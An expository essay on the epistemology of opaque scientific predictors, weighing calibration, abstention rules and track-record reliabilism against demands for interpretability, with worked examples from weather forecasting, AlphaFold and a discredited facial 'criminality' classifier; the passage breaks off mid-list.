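# Calibrated uncertainty and abstention as grounds for trusting opaque scientific predictors

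## Opaque predictors, calibration and abstention explained

An opaque predictor is a model whose outputs people can check but whose route from input to output no one can follow. Most opaque predictors used in science are neural networks, programs that adjust a very large number of internal weights until their outputs match a set of known examples. One such network predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, and another predicts next week's weather from today's atmospheric conditions. The predictions are often very good, but reading the weights explains almost nothing about why.

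One proposed response to opacity is to require less understanding of how a predictor works and set stricter requirements for its outputs. Each answer should carry a probability that matches how often such answers turn out right (calibration), and the predictor should give no answer when the chance of error is too high (abstention). Cases without an answer go to a slower or more expensive fallback method, such as a laboratory experiment or a physics calculation. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether this is enough to justify trust.

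### Opacity, legibility and safety

The philosophical vocabulary for opacity comes from work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know at that time every element of the process that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Most scientific computing is essentially opaque to humans because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

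In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) point out that "not knowing" can mean either having no access to the steps or having access but being unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time a human has. Someone who understands a processor's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do that for a large simulation. Opacity also comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, and in kinds. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a system carries out, how the code implements it, and how the code ran on a particular machine with particular data. An engineer can have the code and a full log of a neural network's run, and know exactly which procedure trained it, without knowing what rule the training produced.

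A legible theory is a law, equation or mechanism that people can state, inspect and apply to new questions. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and a person who has learned it from the planets can apply it to a satellite that hasn't been launched. A prediction method can be opaque and still use a legible theory. A weather simulation is opaque in Humphreys's sense, yet it computes from equations of fluid motion that people wrote down and can argue about. (Even so, Creel notes that climate models pick up "kludges", local software fixes with no theoretical motivation.) A neural network trained only on past weather isn't built on such equations, so people can neither follow its arithmetic nor state the rule it uses.

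Every predictor makes errors, so a predictor counts as safe to use when its expected harm stays under a stated limit within a stated range of cases. Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it includes any harm from using the fallback when the predictor abstains. Safety therefore depends on the job as well as on accuracy. A network that misjudges one compound in ten may be safe for choosing which compounds to test next but unsafe for choosing a dose. Safety also depends on the range of cases, since a limit that holds for small soluble proteins may not hold for other proteins.

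### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so claims made at 90% come true 90% of the time. Checking it requires only a record of past forecasts and outcomes. For each stated probability, the checker counts how often the event followed and compares the two. The table below does this for an invented forecaster over 1,000 days, 220 of them rainy. That share is realistic, since rain fell in about 22% of the half-day windows that Bickel, Floehr and Kim examined in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), a study of almost 13 million American rain forecasts.

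| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

This is a reliability table, and it shows that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second forecaster knows only the local climate and says 22% every day. That forecaster's table has one row, showing rain on 220 of 1,000 days, or 22%. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling whether rain is more likely tomorrow than on any other day.

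The difference matters when someone has to act on the forecasts. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, works through the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. If the chance of rain is *p*, the expected annoyance is 1 − *p* with an umbrella and 3*p* without one, so carrying one is better whenever *p* is above 25%. Someone who follows the 22% forecaster never carries an umbrella and gets wet on 220 days, for a total of 660 units. Someone who follows the forecaster in the table carries one on 250 days, 90 of which stay dry, and gets wet on 60 of the other days, for a total of 90 + 180 = 270 units.

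Calibration is still useful in this example. Höltgen proves that if probabilities are calibrated within each group of cases that carry the same stakes, the total loss a person computes in advance equals the total loss that person incurs. The definition of safety needs this property because it lets a user work out the expected harm before suffering it. Calibration does not measure how far the forecasts separate one case from another, which meteorologists call resolution. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), measures both. It equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus the resolution. Lower scores are better, and the 22% forecaster scores 0.172 while the forecaster in the table scores 0.107, a difference due entirely to resolution.

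Bickel and colleagues found that as the National Weather Service forecast rain further ahead, from one day to three, resolution fell steadily while the penalty for miscalibration stayed small. A forecaster who knows less can stay calibrated by forecasting closer to the base rate. The forecasts were still not perfectly calibrated. In the warm season, the three-day forecasts gave rain an average chance of 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time.

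A reliability table also covers only a sample of cases. Suppose a predictor's probabilities are too high by 0.2 on average across a population. By Höltgen's calculation, fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an error below 0.05, so a record of that size will rarely make such a predictor look well calibrated. But the calculation assumes that the sample is an unbiased draw from the population in which the predictor will be used, and in science that assumption is often in doubt.

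### Groups, noise and change

For a quantity such as a temperature, a predictor can give an interval instead of a probability. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. (Papers on abstention often use the same word for the share of cases that get an answer, which is better called the answer rate.) Marginal coverage is calculated over all cases, while conditional coverage is calculated within a particular group or at a particular input. For example, a predictor of the temperature at which proteins unfold might give intervals meant to have 90% coverage, and these might contain the true value for 855 of 900 soluble proteins and 45 of 100 membrane proteins. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%, but coverage for membrane proteins, which is what matters to a biologist who works on them, is 45%.

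Pooled results do not always hide a problem this serious. When Bickel and colleagues split the forecasts by region and season, their main conclusions held up. Even so, in the cool season, the skill score for the Weather Service's one-day forecasts (the proportion by which they beat the base rate) ranged from 0.28 in one region to 0.52 in another. Coverage for a single input is even harder to check, because the exact input rarely recurs and so there is no frequency to count.

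Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the phenomenon, and more examples do not reduce it. Nobody can say when a given radium atom will decay, however many atoms they have watched. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge, as when a network has seen only a handful of membrane proteins and more examples would help. The boundary between the two depends on what people measure. In the 1960s, as Höltgen recounts, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the outcomes of roulette, which looks like pure chance, well enough to use in casinos.

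Misspecification, where none of the models under consideration describes the process that produced the data, is a lack of knowledge that more data will not fix. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, gives the example of fitting a straight boundary to a curved one. The survey groups misspecification with noise under "ambiguity", one of its two grounds for abstaining. The other is "novelty", where an input is too unlike anything in the training data.

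Distribution shift is any difference between the data used for training or calibration and the data met in use. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. For example, a network trained to find cancer in tissue images from some hospitals may receive images from another hospital that look different, although what counts as a tumour has not changed. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. A model that predicts which infections an antibiotic will cure becomes less accurate as resistance spreads, even if the patients and their recorded symptoms look the same as before. Users can sometimes detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but concept shift may not show in the inputs, in which case users can detect it only from new outcomes.

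### When to abstain

C. K. Chow gave the standard rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It takes a few lines to derive. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 20 and an abstention cost 1, the price of the fallback. If the chance of error on the case at hand is *q*, answering costs 20*q* on average and abstaining costs 1 for certain. Answering is cheaper when 20*q* < 1, that is, when *q* is below 5%. The total cost is the sum over cases, so making the cheaper choice each time also makes the total as small as it can be. In general the cutoff is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. (For a yes-or-no question the ratio has to stay below one half. Above that, a coin toss beats abstaining.)

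The next table applies different thresholds to 1,000 invented cases. The predictor is calibrated and gives 500 of its answers at 99% confidence, 200 at 96%, 200 at 90% and 100 at 70%.

| Confidence required | Answer rate | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 63 | 6.3% | 1,260 |
| 90% | 90% | 33 | 3.7% | 760 |
| 95% | 70% | 13 | 1.9% | 560 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 600 |

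Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and the answer rate. Chow's cutoff of 95% gives the lowest total loss. Raising it to 99% would avoid only eight more errors while sending 200 more cases to the fallback. Always abstaining would give a loss of 1,000, less than always answering. If the stated limit on harm were 0.7 per case, this predictor would be safe to use at a threshold of 95% but not at 90%.

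Sometimes errors and abstentions can't be measured in the same unit, as when an error is a missed tumour and an abstention takes hours of microscope time. A user can instead cap the error rate among answered cases and answer as many as possible, or set a minimum answer rate and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's: answer the cases whose expected loss is below some cutoff and abstain on those above it, possibly choosing at random for cases exactly at the cutoff.

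All of this depends on the stated probabilities being accurate. Suppose that the 200 answers given at 96% confidence are actually wrong 15% of the time. The user still sets the threshold at 95% and expects a total cost of 560. But those answers now contain 30 errors instead of 8, which raises the cost to 1,000, the same as switching the predictor off. The user can't detect this from the outputs. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore advise against using estimated confidence scores in Chow's rule, and prefer to choose the threshold from error rates measured on real cases. In the example, that would move the threshold to 99% and reduce the cost to 600. When the probabilities contain errors, using separate thresholds for separate classes can also improve the trade-off between errors and abstentions, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000).

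Measuring how often a predictor is right at each confidence level can help correct its stated probabilities, but does much less to correct how it ranks cases by confidence, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. They compare predictors against a perfect ranking, which places every mistake below every correct answer. With that ranking, a predictor that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of cases without error. Real predictors fall short of this, partly because of noise and limited models, and partly because they are more confident in some wrong answers than in some correct ones. Recalibration that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale doesn't change the order, so at any given answer rate the user refuses the same cases as before. In tests on a standard set of photographs, the most common recalibration method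 brought the probabilities much closer to the actual success rates but hardly narrowed the gap to the perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, narrowed it most.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested the effect of changes in the data, using artificially corrupted photographs and the cancer images from a new hospital system. As the shift grew stronger, accuracy at a given answer rate fell further below the ideal. Abstention no longer picked out the hard cases. This is a worse failure than a drop in accuracy alone, because abstention was supposed to protect against such a drop.

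### The methods, and the dispute

Four kinds of methods are meant to provide trustworthy uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction uses calibration data (cases with known outcomes kept out of training) to size intervals or sets so that they contain the truth at a chosen rate. An ensemble is a group of predictors trained for the same task, and users treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. A Bayesian posterior weights candidate models by their fit to the data and to prior assumptions, and the spread of the weighted predictions measures the uncertainty. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how much a new input differs from the training data, so that the most unusual inputs can go to the fallback.

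All of these start from data already in hand, but the scientist wants an answer about a case that nobody has checked. Durán and Formanek think this gap can be bridged without transparency, because researchers are justified in believing the results of an opaque computation if they have good evidence that the process is reliable, including a history of success. Creel agrees that the record matters but denies that it removes the need for transparency, which scientists want both for explaining things and for catching results caused by a fault in the system. Others would keep the opaque predictor and use an understandable theory alongside it. They disagree about whether a predictor can be relied on somewhere new just because its probabilities have matched the outcomes everywhere anyone has looked, or whether somebody must first understand why it works in order to know where the record stops applying.

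## The view that a tested track record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London uses cases like these to defend opaque predictors in medicine. He argues that when a field's theories are weak, careful testing is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation of why something should work.

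Medical theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more of the breast would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died more often than those who did not. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

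London argues that a good record does not justify every use of a predictor. Regulators should approve a predictor for named tasks, much as they approve a drug for named conditions, and developers should find out where it becomes inaccurate, run trials against standard care and keep auditing it. London's example is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Fewer of these patients died because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, but its predictions could not be used to decide who needed care. If a hospital had used it to send asthmatic patients home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their death rate low, and the predictions would have become false.

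The comparison with drugs is weaker here. A randomised trial compares similar patients with and without the drug, so it shows the drug's effect. A test of a predictor shows only that its outputs matched the outcomes in the sampled cases, and the match may depend on something absent from later cases.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, object that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This matters because patients don't benefit from a system their doctors ignore. But London's trials against standard care would detect this effect, because they measure what happens to patients when real doctors have the system.

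### Justification from outside the algorithm

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) develops the most detailed version of this view, called computational reliabilism. It builds on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. For example, people with good eyesight can justifiably believe what they see without knowing any optics.

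Durán contrasts two ways of justifying belief in an algorithm's output. On the transparency view, a person must see how the algorithm reached the output and have reasons to think their account of how it did so is correct. Computational reliabilists hold that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means accurate enough for the purpose. Its makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it using a range of "reliability indicators", methods, measurements and practices that give people reason to rely on it.

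Durán argues that tracing an output back through a network cannot justify it, because that would be circular. The trace lists the functions that produced the answer, and those same functions would have produced a wrong answer in the same way. Checking whether the answer is right therefore requires evidence other than the trace.

Reliability in this sense is a propensity, meaning what the algorithm *would* do over an appropriate range of cases. A past record is evidence of the propensity but is not the same thing, since a short or lopsided record can flatter a bad algorithm. Durán sorts the indicators that supply the rest of the evidence into three types:

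- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, benchmarks, tests on out-of-distribution data, and validation, which means comparing outputs with independent evidence.
- Scientific practice covers the concepts, theories and expert knowledge that people build into the algorithm or use when they apply it.
- The social construction of reliability covers what other researchers do with the outputs: debating them, trying to replicate them and deciding how much error to tolerate.

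Durán thinks that technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with sound scientific practice. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system built on structured knowledge of diseases, genes and drugs, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could make patients vulnerable to other viruses, such as herpes, especially if their immune systems were already weak. This debate, which took place after the system had produced its result, led the team that had proposed the drug to accept limits on when to rely on the system.

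Calibration and abstention are not on Durán's list, but they fit the scheme. A reliability table compares outputs with outcomes, so calibration tests belong to technical performance. Choosing which groups to test separately for coverage takes scientific knowledge, such as knowing that membrane proteins differ from soluble ones. The threshold for abstaining is partly social, since it depends on how much error a community will accept and how much it will spend on the fallback.

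Abstention also changes what people are judging, from the network alone to the network combined with a rule for refusing to answer. A well-chosen threshold for refusing lowers the error rate among the answers given, without changing the network. The combination is therefore a more reliable process, and a reliabilist could trust it without trusting the network alone, provided that somebody has tested the rule too.

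### Why accuracy is not enough

Durán's example of an accurate but unreliable algorithm is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Wu and Zhang trained it on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom had convictions or were wanted by the police, and defended it against many objections in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016). Its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 61% for labelling every man "non-criminal". Durán gives the accuracy as about 95%, but that figure is the chance that the network scored a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one.

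Wu and Zhang tried to disprove their own result. When they shuffled the labels and retrained their classifiers, average accuracy fell to 48%, so the classifiers were not just memorising faces. When they added enough visual noise to mask traces of particular cameras, the network still scored 77%.

Durán objects that criminality isn't a property of faces. It depends on laws, which change, and on the social and psychological conditions that criminologists study. Nothing in the network connected its two categories to these. Durán calls this sort of work "just a bunch of data analysis". It can still be useful if other researchers later test the outputs against established knowledge in the field, as a clinical trial tests a proposed drug. Without such tests, high accuracy shows only that the network can separate these two sets of photographs.

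Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, explain how it could do so. The police had supplied or published the "criminal" photographs, while Wu and Zhang had collected the others from the web, so any consistent difference between the sources would separate the groups. Shuffling the labels could not expose this, because it breaks their link with the source as well as with crime. To show how easily this mistake happens, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on American mugshots and on ordinary photographs from another collection. It sorted unseen photographs from those two sources with 95.86% accuracy. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal.

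A reliabilist can welcome this result, since an external test exposed the classifier without anyone having to trace its workings. But an ordinary calibration test, using data from the same two sources, would have missed the problem. That data would have had the same flaw, so the classifier could have been perfectly calibrated on it. Someone had to suspect the sources before it made sense to test the classifier on data from a third.

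### The AlphaFold trilemma

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network for predicting protein structures, is a harder case because it is accurate and proteins really do have shapes. It has predicted more than 200 million structures. The main archive of structures determined mostly by experiment held about 170,000 in 2020. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that researchers usually take the predicted structures at face value and build on them without checking. Zakharova argues that three plausible claims about this practice can't all be true:

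- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge can't be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way to access it.

Nobody has a general theory of how proteins fold. If AlphaFold's predictions follow from some principle, it is in the network's weights, where no one can read it. If an unreadable principle cannot be scientific knowledge, neither can the untested predictions that follow from it.

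Zakharova gives up the claim that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise, so no individual needs to have it in mind. Such knowledge must be something that could be stated as a proposition, come from a system that filters out falsehoods, and be something further research can build on. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle meets these conditions, but the argument assumes that the network contains such a principle. She acknowledges that AlphaFold may instead use shortcuts unrelated to how proteins fold, and leaves that question for another investigation. If it does use shortcuts, science has mostly correct predictions but no hidden theory behind them.

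A simpler response is to drop the demand for a theory and say that reliability is enough. Zakharova thinks computational reliabilism can't support this for novel outputs. Validation compares outputs with known results, but a new protein has no measured structure to compare with. There is also no theory of folding to consult, and experts can't check the predicted structure themselves.

This is true of each output taken alone, but reliabilists validate the process that produces the outputs. They test it on cases whose answers the testers have but the predictor was not given, and then rely on it for similar cases. Protein structures that laboratories solve after a network has been trained can serve as such tests. *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) defends reliance on AlphaFold2 in this way, arguing that what matters is whether trustworthy researchers have established its reliability empirically for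 the context in question. Zakharova's objection still applies when a new protein differs in kind from all the tested ones, because the track record then includes no similar cases.

Scholars also disagree about the role of other scientists. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, argues that accounts like Durán and Formanek's fit poorly with the networks of trust that scientific work requires. Song (2026) thinks that the reliability of AlphaFold's predictions comes from their ties to other scientific products and communities. Such ties are good evidence of reliability only if they would expose errors. According to Zakharova, laboratory tests in drug discovery come late and are not designed to confirm the protein's structure. Researchers might therefore see only that a drug failed, and not that the predicted structure was wrong.

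### Knowing the odds and knowing the case

A reliabilist could say that each prediction rests on a known generalisation, that AlphaFold is right in some high percentage of cases. Zakharova replies that in a lottery where one ticket in a million wins, a ticket holder can know the odds without knowing that their ticket will lose. Similarly, someone can know how often AlphaFold is right without knowing the shape of a particular protein. Zakharova also imagines a "science guru" with an excellent record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries. Nobody would treat the guru's next prediction as scientific knowledge, or award a prize for it.

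One reply is that decisions need only sound odds. A person can sensibly decline to buy a lottery ticket without knowing that it would lose. Similarly, Chow's rule for abstaining uses the chance of error and how bad an error would be compared with abstaining, and doesn't require anyone to know the answer. The reply seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic when a laboratory is choosing which of a thousand compounds to test first.

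 The odds settle the order of testing, and the tests settle the rest.

The reply does not justify treating a prediction as a fact. Suppose a project relies on ten predicted structures, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is only 60%. A researcher who treats each structure as known will overlook the 40% chance that at least one is wrong. Researchers mostly do take the structures at face value, so to follow the reply they would have to start keeping track of how likely each prediction is to be right.

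A deeper difficulty is that an opaque predictor's odds come from its record and hold only for cases like those in the record. People trust the odds of a lottery, by contrast, because they understand lotteries. They know how many tickets there are and how the draw works, so they could calculate the odds of next week's draw even if nobody had recorded the earlier ones.

Wu and Zhang showed how much the odds can change. By their figures, the network flagged 89% of convicted men and 7% of other men. Among their photographs, 39% of which showed "criminals", a flagged man had an 89% chance of being one. But they took the crime rate in China to be 0.36%, and at that rate the chance would be just 4.39%. Even the lower figure is right only if the 89% and 7% hold for new photographs, which the third collection used by Bowyer and colleagues gives little reason to expect. Reliable odds are enough for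 many decisions, but they may stop being reliable when the cases change.

### Rare but serious errors

Some errors are too rare to affect a track record much but serious enough to destroy trust. Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, argues that a single such error can be reason to stop considering an algorithm reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) addresses this argument. One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, converted a velocity reading to a number format too small to hold it.

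In principle, Chow's rule can account for the severity of an error. If an error is 2,000 times as bad as an abstention, instead of 20 times, the predictor should answer only when the chance of error is below 0.05%. But it takes about 6,000 correct answers in a row, all on cases from the relevant population, to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low. For rare kinds of cases, there may never be that many to test.

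Durán traces serious errors either to chance or to a fault in the reliability indicators, and proposes a remedy for each.

| Source of the error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A one-off arithmetic fault | Run the algorithm again, and look for a systematic fault if the error returns |
| An indicator that no longer fits the conditions | Face recognition when people start wearing masks | Suspend trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm |
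| An incorrect indicator | Accuracy alone, for the "criminal" face classifier | Replace it with an indicator that has better scientific support |
| A missing indicator | A program that flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let scrutiny by the relevant community override the earlier judgement |

Running most neural networks again does little to show whether a serious error is typical, because a trained network usually gives the same output for the same input. Community scrutiny can catch errors that the tests did not cover, but often only after they have caused harm.

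Suspending trust is the remedy closest to abstention. The difference is that people suspend trust in an algorithm for a whole setting, while a predictor abstains case by case. Durán accepts that reliability can be local in this way. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. (Disagreeing with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong, but it does mean that the American record could not settle the matter.)

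To suspend trust in time, someone has to notice that the conditions have changed. Some changes, such as masks, are easy to see. The Ariane engineers had a specification for their software and the equations of flight, so they could have checked whether the new rocket's velocity would stay within the software's limits. Users of an opaque predictor have no such list of the conditions its accuracy depends on. Wu and Zhang took steps to rule out the effects of lighting and cameras. But many of their "non-criminal" photographs came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, and they later admitted they had been unable to control for social class.

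## The view that reliability cannot be judged without understanding

The social class of the men in Wu and Zhang's photographs may have caused systematic error, which more data of the same sort cannot reduce. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that a record of success never rules out such errors, and that people can't plausibly estimate them for a model whose assumptions they can't review.

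### Why every error bar rests on assumptions

Statistical errors are those with a known distribution. If a hundred weighings of a powder scatter according to a known distribution, a formula gives the likely error of their average. Systematic errors are all the others. They can come from a scale that reads two grams heavy, an unbalanced sample, a wrong model or a poor fit, and even random noise counts if nobody knows its distribution. A hundred readings from the scale that reads heavy agree well with one another, but they are all two grams too high. Estimating that error requires a further assumption, such as that a second scale is accurate, and that assumption needs its own support.

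Collecting more data doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose the measurements are 1, 2 and 3 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The line *y* = *x* fits perfectly and predicts 4 at *x* = 4. But the curve *y* = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) also fits perfectly for any value of *c*, because the added term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 4 it predicts 4 + 6*c*, which can be any number. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and Scorzato thinks neural networks illustrate it especially well. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, so if someone added any prediction they liked to the data, some setting of the weights would fit both. A real network's predictions therefore depend on its architecture as well as its data, and perhaps also on its random starting weights.

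Error bars have the same problem. A Bayesian posterior covers only the class of models that somebody chose. Standard frequentist estimates assume that the model is right for some weights near the fitted ones. Developers who train a second network to catch the first one's unreliable answers then rely on the second network as well.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that even the success rate on held-out cases depends on assumptions. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the success rate on *n* test cases differs from the true accuracy by *ε* or more. It is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²), or about 1.3% for 1,000 cases and a margin of five percentage points. Like Höltgen's calculation for calibration, this bound holds only if the test cases fairly represent future ones. It also requires that the developers never used the test cases to choose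 the model.

Scorzato argues that scientists can't avoid error by accepting only assumptions they have tested. They tested Newton's laws in every way they could think of for over two centuries before discovering that the laws don't always hold. Defenders of opaque predictors can use this example too, because Newton's laws are about as easy to understand as a theory can be, yet scientists could not tell from reading them where they would fail. Scorzato accepts that traditional science has no assumption-free guarantee either, so the dispute is about how well people can examine the assumptions in each case.

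### How much a model assumes

Scorzato compares models by their *epistemic complexity*, the length of the shortest full statement of a model's assumptions in any language. The statement must include everything needed to derive the model's results and compare them with measurements, but it can leave out the derivation itself. A person who knows the equations behind a weather simulation knows most of what it assumes, even without following its calculations. Scorzato therefore doesn't require the step-by-step trace that Durán rejects as circular. Interpretability in this sense is the inverse of epistemic complexity and doesn't vary with the reader's skill.

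Scorzato roughly estimates that a typical scientific theory and the background science it uses take between 100 and 10,000 characters to state. A modern network may have billions of weights, and stating its model in full requires including either those weights or the training data and starting weights that produced them. If researchers knew a few simple rules that made the result independent of such details, they could state those rules instead. They have such rules for many random simulations in physics, but nobody has found them for deep networks.

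Length seems to depend on language, since anyone can shorten a theory by inventing a word that means all of it. Scorzato blocks this move by requiring the terms to refer to things people can measure. Consider a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its last layer reduces each picture to a number between 0 and 1, so one line seems to state the whole model: "cat" if the number is below one half. But someone can alter a picture too slightly for any person to notice and move the number from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A quantity that jumps when nothing visible has changed isn't measurable in the required sense, so the one-line statement doesn't count. (Scorzato admits that this rules out only the easy shortcut. A short, measurable statement of what the network does might still exist.)

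High complexity makes a model's error harder to estimate. It doesn't make the model inaccurate, and Scorzato doesn't think it justifies rejecting a network when no simpler model covers the same phenomena. To estimate error, scientists compare a model with its serious rivals, and for a theory with few assumptions they mostly agree on which rivals count. A network with a billion weights has countless variants that are no more complex and fit about as well, so its error range is wider and the limits of that range are less certain. A network's failures are also harder to learn from. When a short theory fails, scientists have only a few places to look for the fault. Retraining a network may fix a failure, but it is difficult to tell what the retraining made worse.

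Scientists can usually state where a traditional theory applies in measurable terms, as the Ariane engineers could for their software. But when nobody knows which features of the input a network uses, any rule for abstaining on unfamiliar cases rests on a guess about which kinds of unfamiliarity matter.

Scorzato exempts uses in which something else checks the answers, as when a laboratory tests every compound that a network proposes. Such checks don't help when a system must act in real time, or when someone needs to know how many good compounds the network missed.

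The weakest step in the argument is from there being *many* assumptions to people being unable to assess them. Accurate predictions in twenty very different hospitals would test all of a network's weights together, and a reliabilist can say that this is the assessment that matters. Such a record is weaker evidence of reliability the more differently two networks with the same record can behave in a new setting.

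### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained 50 networks to recognise objects in photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. On ordinary test photographs the networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, which check behaviour under a particular kind of change. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy varied less between networks under other kinds of image damage.

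The team also trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the seed. Two of these networks had nearly identical calibration on every type of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a type that was not in it. A hospital that had tested both networks only on the familiar cameras could not have known that the choice between them mattered.

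This is good evidence for Scorzato's claim that details nobody understands can affect the result. It is weaker evidence that people need to understand the network, since the team exposed the differences without reading any weights. They did need to know that hospitals buy new cameras, but knowing that doesn't require understanding the network.

Readable models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a textbook model of an epidemic, in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of *β* per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so cases grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Early case counts can be used to estimate that difference, but not *β* and *D* separately. In an invented example, a growth rate of 0.2 per day fits *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5 exactly as well as *β* = 0.25 and *D* = 20, but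 the share of the population infectious at the peak would be about 15% with the first pair of values and about 48% with the second.

Being able to read a model's equations doesn't prevent the problem, but here it lets anyone see that measuring how long people stay infectious would solve it. Someone with 50 networks that disagree about pixelated photographs has no such equations from which to work out what to measure.

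Later work extends the finding to forecasting. *Same Error, Different Function*, a 2026 paper on financial time series, links the differences between equally accurate models to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) covers models that are equally accurate but forecast different paths over time. The usual statistical tests miss the difference because they compare only the sizes of the models' errors. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) partly addresses the problem by defining the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. Such a test would help a laboratory choose between two networks, but it can't expose a mistake that both make because it relies on their disagreements.

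### Evidence from outside the model

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people often blame opacity for what is actually a lack of evidence. In her view, the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her subject is how models help people understand phenomena, not whether the models' predictions are reliable.

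She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- A melanoma network tells skin cancers from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already had extensive evidence that appearance is a guide to melanoma, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
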